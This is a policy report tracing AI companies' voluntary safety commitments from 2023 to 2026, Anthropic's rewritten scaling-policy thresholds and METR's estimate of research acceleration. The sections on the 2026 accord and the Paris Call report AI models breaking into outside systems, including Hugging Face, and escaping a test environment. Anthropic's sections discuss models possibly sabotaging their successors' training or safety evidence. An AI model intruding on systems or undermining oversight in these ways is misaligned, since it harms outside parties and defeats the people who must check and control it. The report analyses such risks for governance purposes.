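In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts test their models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to guard their model weights, the learned numbers needed to run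 a copy of the model. The other commitments covered rewards for people who report flaws, labels for AI-generated sound and images, public reports on models, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. The companies said they would keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

One clause in the White House commitments comes close to covering automated research. It lists the risks that red-teaming had to cover, including "the capacity for models to make copies of themselves" (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). Asilomar's Principle 22 had covered both self-replication and self-improvement, but this clause covers only self-replication. It would not apply to a model that wrote better training code for its successor without copying itself. A lab could report such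 a model under the promise to share information on "dangerous or emergent capabilities", but the lab itself would have to decide that the ability was dangerous.

The commitments also have a gap for internal use, where automated research is most likely to happen. Companies promised a detailed red-teaming regime, with independent experts, for "all major public releases", which would not cover a lab's best research agent if the lab kept it for its own staff. The July version also covered only models more powerful than the best in the industry, so a company catching up with a rival could argue that its new model was exempt. The September version instead set the threshold at the company's own best model.

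### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. They looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies met each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. For example, a company counted as having "empowered" its trust and safety team if it named such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or authority. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team resolved their disagreements.

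Companies met 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. Average scores varied more across the eight commitments than across most of the companies.

| Commitment | Average of 16 companies | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
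| Labelling AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Sharing information | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
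| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

The score for labelling is high partly because half the companies made no models that produce sound or images and so passed automatically. The other half averaged 84%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment.

By the end of 2024, only two of the 16 signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, could show that they had met the parts of the pledge most relevant to automated research. The indicator that includes self-replication was one of the least often met, and only these two had published evidence of red-teaming that covered every risk on the list. They were also the only companies with evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine their models.

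A zero in this audit means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights, since a detailed account would help a thief. The table's two averages for weight security both come from the paper, and they differ only in whether Palantir, which mostly builds on other companies' models, gets zero or full marks.

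Other scores depended on judgement. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the combinations, often because the commitments were vague. The scorers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions undermined them. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

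Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the pledge had changed what a company did. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September, though both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that suited the commitments. For example, one promise was to establish or join a forum for sharing safety practices, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum that same month, which they may have been about to do anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after signing a pledge, what they did because of it.

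### The Seoul promise to stop

Companies made a much stronger pledge at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 companies agreed to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would become intolerable. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories included most of the leading American labs, as well as Mistral AI in France, Samsung in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai in China.

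The word "develop" matters for automated research because a promise about deployment alone would let a lab train a dangerous model and, on a narrow reading, use it internally to build the next one. But the commitments don't mention automated research, and each company chooses its own risks and thresholds. A company whose framework covered only biological weapons and cyberattacks could hand all its research to AI and still comply with the wording of the promise.

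Companies had to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Ten were among the original 16 signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, were among four that joined later. That left eight of the 20 signatories, including IBM, Samsung, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai, without a published framework ten months after the deadline.

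Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so it can't have caused those. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February 2025, just as the pledge's deadline arrived. They might have written something eventually, but the timing is the best evidence that a government pledge made companies act sooner than they otherwise would have.

The companies did publish frameworks. Six of the twelve cover automated research, and only five of those also set conditions for halting development. Whether the rest of the Seoul promise constrains companies depends on what they do when a model reaches a threshold, and on whether they have kept that threshold in place until then.

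### The AI Safety Index of 2026

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Asilomar conference, grades AI companies in its regular AI Safety Index. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. They relied mostly on public policies, research and disclosures, and on a survey that five of the companies completed.

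Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received failing grades, which may partly reflect how little they disclosed, since they were among the four companies that didn't answer the survey. Companies did worst on existential safety, which covers keeping control of very capable systems.

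The most important finding on the Seoul promise is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pause commitments. These were promises to stop training or deploying models that approached dangerous thresholds until required safeguards were in place. The reviewers called these changes "moving the goalposts". The report also describes companies that once broadly prohibited military work and now seek it, which has little to do with self-improvement but is another example of companies abandoning a voluntary limit.

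The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, so it is not a neutral judge, and its panel included prominent researchers who share its worries, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Two months before the index came out, the institute responded to news of a possible White House order on AI testing by saying that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). Mistral objected that the index penalises companies for releasing their models' weights, which lets customers add their own safety controls and outsiders inspect the models.

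These objections weaken the grades more than the finding on pauses. Another panel might well give Anthropic a B or Mistral a pass, but anyone can check the finding on pauses by comparing old and new versions of the companies' published policies. In December 2025, METR still found conditions for halting development in all four companies' policies, so the dispute is over how much force such conditions retained after the companies revised them.

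### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a new pledge at the White House. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" in the pledge's title is Trump's new name for AI, not a reference to machines far smarter than people. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to adopt the term.

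The text is about a page long and sets out four layers of control. Companies should monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment, including whether the models hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent auditor or evaluator. Finally, a committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

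The accord passages that the Free Press Journal quoted in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) don't mention self-improvement or automated research. The accord's first layer could cover both, since it extends to training and names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats only as examples. But that layer has no threshold and doesn't require anyone to stop. The accord also doesn't offer the help with pacing AI development that Amodei and other lab employees had requested in July. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

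The accord's emphasis on hacking reflects the events of that summer. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering outside systems without permission. Meta had also disclosed an incident. These companies were promising to prevent something that had just embarrassed them and could expose them to lawsuits.

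Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord creates no legal duties, although its text allows that laws might follow. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company can even choose who conducts its outside audit and which controls the audit examines. Outsiders will still be able to see some of the results, and will easily notice if a signatory hasn't named an auditor or a board committee by late 2027.

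### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, including Britain, France, Japan, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) counts six countries and ten companies, adding the Japanese lab Sakana AI. On either count, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

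One clause of the Paris Call is more relevant to automated research than anything in the earlier pledges to governments, though the Call doesn't mention self-improvement by name either. In that clause, developers promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". This covers research agents that are never released, which the 2023 promise on red-teaming left out. The Paris Call also lists loss of control among the risks that a common testing framework should address, and suggests that companies and governments share information about serious incidents in which AI escapes control.

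A company that signs must be able to stop its models, but the text doesn't specify when it must stop them. A lab could therefore satisfy the clause with a well-tested off switch, without slowing its automated research. If a model runs on the company's own computers, the company may already have most of what it needs to stop it. Stopping is harder to guarantee when hundreds of agents run at once, or when one escapes its test environment, as OpenAI's models did.

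Elsewhere the wording is looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak, and Stanciuc noted that it set no shared risk limits. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Seoul commitments, made two and a half years earlier, as groundwork, but doesn't repeat the promise not to develop a model whose risks a company can't contain. Companies now pledge to be able to stop, rather than to stop under certain conditions.

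### Do companies keep only the promises that pay?

A common explanation for this record is that companies keep the promises that suit their business and neglect those that work against it. The White House audit offers some support for this. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since a list of abilities is also advertising. Only two could show that their trust and safety teams, which can delay a product, had real resources or authority.

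Yet commercial interest explains other scores badly. Model weights are among a lab's most valuable assets, and a rival could save a fortune by stealing them. If commercial interest decided everything, weight security should have scored near the top, but it came last. This is probably largely because companies keep their security measures secret, so protection may be good despite the low score. Secrecy can't explain why there was no evidence that half the companies rewarded people for reporting flaws in their AI, because a reward scheme works only if people know about it, and it would have cost them little. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI, although such work is cheap and good for a company's image.

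Companies neglected even some promises that took little effort to keep, which suggests that effort only partly explains which promises they kept. Many of the 2023 commitments were vague and had no deadline, and nobody was responsible for checking them. The Seoul promise to publish a framework was clearer and had a date, and most of the largest companies kept it. Eight signatories did not, although writing a framework takes only some staff time. Most of those eight were further from the frontier, where fewer people were watching.

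Companies have been worse at keeping promises that would delay a product. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Six months later, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had promised, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly cited in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Outside testing can delay a launch and gives outsiders access to an unreleased product. OpenAI and Anthropic still signed agreements for such access with the American institute later in 2024.

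The promise to stop developing a dangerous model is the most demanding of the pledges, but only once a model comes close to the threshold. In May 2024, when AI could do little research unaided, a lab gave up almost nothing by making that promise. By 2026, keeping it might have meant halting the work on which the company's value depended. An audit in 2024 would have found no violation, because no model had reached the threshold.

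If the Safety Index is right, the four leading companies weakened their pause commitments during this period, as the commercial explanation predicts. They may also have had better reasons, such as finding that a threshold was badly drawn or that a pause by one lab would only let a less careful rival take the lead. The Seoul commitments let companies set their own thresholds, so a company could revise them in its own framework without asking the governments to which it had made the promise.

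## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its rewritten research thresholds

Anthropic was the first AI company to publish a safety framework and has revised it eight times since September 2023. Five of those revisions changed the rules on automated research. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the policy's pause commitment, two weeks after saying it was getting harder to show that its best model was below the research threshold.

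### The rules from 2023 to 2026

The first version of the policy had no threshold for AI research. Its closest threshold was for "autonomous replication and adaptation", a model's ability to copy itself and keep going without human help. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company decided in October 2024 that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't call for stronger safeguards. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing and added a new threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development.

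In March 2025 Anthropic split the research threshold into two, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept both. Each called for safeguards from a numbered series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and for an "affirmative case", a written argument in which the company identifies the main risks from models pursuing harmful goals of their own and explains how it has reduced those risks to an acceptable level.

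Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the two thresholds with one, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) reworded it five weeks later.

| Version | Threshold for automated research | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | None for research; autonomous replication and adaptation instead | Higher safety standards, with a pause if Anthropic couldn't meet them |
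| 2.0, October 2024 | One research threshold, covering both entry-level research and dramatic acceleration | Stronger safeguards, which version 2.1 described in more detail |
| 2.1, March 2025 | AI R&D-4: a model could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely | ASL-3 security and an affirmative case |
| 2.1, March 2025 | AI R&D-5: "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | At least ASL-4 security, and probably an affirmative case |
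| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Work towards goals on security, logging and alignment testing; publish risk reports |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help | Same as 3.0 |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much | Same as 3.0 |

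"Effective scaling" combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. Version 3.4 was still current on December 2, 2026, according to Anthropic (2026).

### What crossing AI R&D-4 would have required

Under version 2.2, Anthropic first checked whether a model could complete a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. If it couldn't, it was below both research thresholds. If it could, the company began testing for the thresholds, and staff had to argue in a report that the model was still far enough below them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the decision. If the company couldn't show that the model was below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" it and apply the required safeguards.

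A model that crossed AI R&D-4 needed ASL-3 security, which protects the model's weights against criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not against a government that singles out Anthropic. The company expected the security work to occupy 5–10% of its employees. If the security wasn't ready, Anthropic could use equally strong temporary measures. Failing that, it would delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security was in place.

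By February 2026, this part of the rule did little to constrain Anthropic. The company had adopted ASL-3 security nine months earlier because of the risk from biological and chemical weapons, and under version 2.2 that security was enough to continue training. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed AI R&D-4, the main new requirement would have been the affirmative case. The company would also have had to confirm that the model was well below AI R&D-5.

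The affirmative case was still the more relevant safeguard. Anthropic explained in the changelog that the danger at AI R&D-4 generally came from AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which protection against theft does little to prevent.

Crossing AI R&D-5 would have required much stricter safeguards, including at least ASL-4 security, which would protect the weights from theft by governments. Anthropic never specified what ASL-4 security would involve.

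### Claude Opus 4.6 and the sabotage risk reports

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. But it said that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". The threshold describes a person's job, and a model can pass many programming tests without being able to do that job, so somebody has to judge how much the missing abilities matter.

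Anthropic had prepared for this difficulty when it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, by promising to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the Opus 4.6 report the same day it announced the model. Sabotage here includes an AI system tampering with its successors' training, or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. A lab that hands much of its research to AI gives the system many opportunities to do this.

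The reports were a sensible response to a threshold that nobody could measure well, because Anthropic had to write a report whether or not it thought the model had crossed the threshold. They also included much of what an affirmative case would cover. But Anthropic promised only to write the reports, whereas an affirmative case had to show that the risks were acceptable.

A strict reader of version 2.2 could object that a company should act as though its model has crossed a threshold if that is hard to rule out. Anthropic answered that it had ruled the threshold out, though with difficulty. This conclusion rested on Anthropic's own subjective assessment, so outsiders had little to check it against.

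### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24. Version 2.2 had described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but the new version has no such commitment. Version 2.2 had also listed promises that the policy helped to satisfy, including the Seoul pledge, in which Anthropic had agreed not to develop a model whose risks it couldn't contain.

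The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated research, Anthropic recommends that any developer make a strong argument that neither government-backed teams nor malicious employees, up to and including the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing its models. The developer should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic says of these industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

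Anthropic's own plan is easier to carry out. The company plans to fund ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and keep logs of all critical AI development work. It would use AI to search those logs for problems, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". These goals are part of its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic can change them and describes them as "not hard commitments". *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished one goal, on finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, almost three months early. This is weak evidence that the roadmap influences what the company does, because Anthropic chose goals it expected to reach.

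Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months, assessing the danger from its models and explaining why it is going ahead. The reports cover some models used only internally, including any that do large-scale, fully autonomous research. This closes part of the gap in the 2023 White House commitments, which allowed a lab to keep its best research agent secret. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes about 60 pages to the possibility that its models have harmful goals. Anthropic therefore still writes something close to an affirmative case, although the policy no longer requires it to conclude that the risk is acceptable before proceeding.

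### Anthropic's reasons and Karnofsky's defence

Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on every developer, so if one careful company paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it described "has not yet arisen".

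The second reason concerned honesty. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, explains that under the old rules a company that declared a threshold crossed had to pay for expensive safeguards or stop. That gave the company an incentive not to declare the crossing. Subjective thresholds make this worse, since a company can keep finding reasons why its model is just below the threshold.

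Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it. He had helped develop the idea of such policies with METR in 2023, and said that getting companies to pause voluntarily had never been a main goal. He wanted the policies to push companies into building safeguards and to give regulators tested rules to copy. In his view, the original text gave too strong an impression that Anthropic would pause alone.

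Karnofsky's argument was most specific on AI R&D-5, a capability level that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights against governments by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or limiting use of the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He thought pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals recruit staff and raise money. He could imagine circumstances that would justify pausing alone, but he could not define them well enough to promise to do it.

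He is probably right that the requirement was extremely costly. But part of his case relies on a report by the think tank RAND, which called its highest security level, level 5, currently impossible. The minimum for AI R&D-5 was ASL-4, which Williams and Freund equate with RAND's level 4. Anthropic had warned that it might need something stronger, so the old text left open whether the requirement would be impossible to meet or only very expensive.

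### The earlier competitor clause

The old pause commitment always had an exception. Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer coming close to causing a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help to prevent. In October 2024 the company broadened this exception into a more ordinary clause about competitors, in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

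Before version 3.0, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if a rival was careless. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and promises to delay development in only two situations. First, if it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained or until it loses its lead. Second, if all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety, Anthropic must at least match them.

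The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which will be most of the time. The old clause required it to keep its safeguards unless it had reason to think that a competitor was behaving dangerously, whereas the new one gives it no duty to delay when it is unsure. Version 3.1 added that the company remains free to pause in other situations, and version 3.4 says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

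### Was it a broken promise?

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports. But they had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. They considered three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the competitor clause when the time came, or drop it openly. They preferred dropping it openly, because using the clause would have tempted the company to argue that its contribution to the danger was small.

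They also objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. The policy requires outside review only when a risk report covers a model above the research threshold and omits important information. Later events weaken this objection a little. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. METR also reviewed the August report's section on automated research, although Anthropic did not think any model in the report had crossed the threshold.

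Others thought that Anthropic had misled people who relied on its word. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects examples of how Anthropic staff had described the policy. In an earlier online discussion, a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company.

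Hubinger later said he had claimed only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them. The policy had always allowed for revisions. But the employees had given their assurances to answer people who doubted that a company racing to build AI could restrain itself. Critics also said the promise had helped Anthropic recruit people worried about safety and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more interested in regulation.

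Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supported version 3.0, conceded part of this. He said the original text and many employees' statements had presented the commitments as "much more ironclad" than they were, and that this showed poor judgement. He agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He didn't accept that it had harmed the prospects for regulation, because companies had hoped to show that such rules worked so that legislators would adopt them.

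Mowshowitz and Habryka agreed with Anthropic that it shouldn't pause merely because an unworkable policy told it to, but they wanted it to face consequences for having made the promise. Mowshowitz gave the company credit for announcing the change before it broke the old rule, but thought it should now describe its plans as intentions. His point about trust is sound, because if Anthropic can drop a commitment with little loss, neither its rivals nor a government can safely plan around the next one.

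### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic soon needed to clarify the single threshold it introduced in February 2026, which was compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1. Under that reading, if computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, effective scaling is ninefold a year, and doubling the rate means two years of that growth in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

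This is a much higher bar than doubling productivity. By Kwa's central estimate, Anthropic's researchers were already more than twice as productive in the second quarter of 2026, so if the threshold referred to productivity, the company might have crossed it that spring. Anthropic said that it had always meant the pace of progress, and that the change did not significantly alter the policy. The 2025 thresholds support this, because AI R&D-5 also concerned the rate of scaling.

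The July revision again made the threshold harder to meet. Suppose chip shortages would have cut the pace of progress in half, but AI tools brought it back to normal. Version 3.1 would count that as doubling, because progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, but version 3.4 doesn't, because progress is no faster than before. The trend also now has to seem likely to lead to greater acceleration, whereas previously it was enough that it "could".

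Anthropic gave a reasonable explanation. It wanted the threshold to capture the beginning of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and a steady pace of progress might not accelerate. It admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". Still, both revisions settled an open question in the way that made the threshold harder to reach. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless determined in November that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected.

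### What the policy did change

The old policy clearly affected Anthropic's conduct at least once. In May 2025 the company decided it could no longer adequately show that its newest model was below the threshold for helping novices with chemical or biological weapons. It hadn't shown that the model was dangerous, and nine months later it still lacked compelling evidence either way. But it followed the policy and adopted the ASL-3 safeguards. These included limits on how fast data can leave the company's network and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers.

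Karnofsky believed that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something much like the policy. Many teams had to cooperate, some had other priorities, and customers complained when the classifiers blocked harmless requests. A written goal, and an officer responsible for it, helped settle the resulting disputes. Karnofsky had an interest in saying that the policy worked, but his account is more credible because he was also arguing for replacing it and wasn't sure that these safeguards had been worth the effort.

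Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on May 14, 2025, also removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The company reasoned that weapons risks came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model.

These safeguards affected automated research only indirectly. ASL-3 security was one of the requirements for AI R&D-4, so Anthropic met that requirement in advance. The safeguards made a model harder to steal or misuse, but did not limit how much research Claude could do inside the company.

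The other record of compliance is Anthropic's October 2024 review of the policy's first year, which listed four shortfalls. These included a round of tests that finished three days late and tests that left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the company hadn't designed its tests to show that a model was a safe distance below the threshold. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk.

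The fourth shortfall was the only one that clearly concerned autonomy. The policy had named placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act on its own, and Anthropic replaced them without first updating the policy. It thought the new tasks were better, and they may have been. The switch affected how the company measured its models but didn't change how it used them in research. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the shortfalls, but it also loosened some of the rules it had broken, such as by extending the time between rounds of tests from three months to six.

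### Why the rule changed when it did

On February 10 Anthropic said that it was struggling to rule out AI R&D-4, and on February 24 it dropped that threshold. Its leaders thought they might soon reach AI R&D-5, which could have stopped development. The timing raises the suspicion that the company kept a strict rule while it barely restricted its work, and gave it up as the restriction was close to taking effect.

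But Anthropic did not rush the rewrite in response to Opus 4.6. According to Thomas, staff could read early discussions of a policy like version 3.0 in January 2025, and drafts close to the final text had circulated widely for at least three months. Anthropic also didn't need the rewrite to keep using Opus 4.6. It already had ASL-3 security and had just published a sabotage risk report, so declaring that the model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold would probably have meant some additional writing and some embarrassment.

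On a more charitable reading, Anthropic replaced an unworkable rule with an honest one while it could still do so openly. The long drafting process supports this reading, and critics such as Habryka also found the old rule unworkable. But the rule was unworkable because it might soon require a long pause, which Anthropic's leaders did not intend to carry out alone. Even a plan that began in January 2025 could have been meant to escape the rule before it took effect. Karnofsky called the change urgent and wished it had come sooner.

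For AI R&D-5, the two readings describe the same event. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when it faced the prospect of having to act on it, and was more open about this than it had to be.

The change to AI R&D-4 is harder to explain charitably. Anthropic could have written an affirmative case without help from its rivals and without achieving a level of security it considered out of reach. It could have dropped AI R&D-5 and kept the requirement to write one. Instead, it replaced a duty to show that the risk was acceptable with a duty to report the risk, just as its models were becoming able to do a junior researcher's work.

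## Anthropic reaches its threshold and delays a training run

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. On November 10 it told investors that it had met the research threshold in its new policy, and on November 30 it announced that it had postponed a training run. The policy didn't require the postponement, so the timing alone doesn't show that the policy caused it.

### A factor just under two

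On August 14 Anthropic published a risk report on its models as of July 15. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that these included Model 2, an internal model the company had no plans to release. The company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

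Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's best research tests had become too easy. Once the newest models score near the top of a test, the test can no longer show whether the next model is slightly or much better.

In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its evidence was too weak to show that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about the use of its models. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also objected that research could speed up a great deal before AI could do all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own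 tests. It asked Anthropic for leading indicators that would reveal acceleration earlier.

Anthropic wrote in its August report that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

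The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would have been equally accurate for a factor of 1.2, and readers could not tell which was closer. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by July 15, although according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

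### The first warnings to investors

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. To do this, a company files a prospectus that describes its business and its risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. In the first version of its prospectus, from October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterward.

A week later, on November 2, Anthropic filed a new version acknowledging that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards. It also warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy. The missed acceleration exposes a weakness in the if-then design, since a safeguard that depends on a threshold can come too late if the company recognises the crossing only in hindsight.

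### What METR found inside the company

Three days later METR published the results of a much larger investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records and staff.

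Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applied to well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. The team would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

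That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted about equally well. The benchmark data alone therefore can't show whether the pace had doubled.

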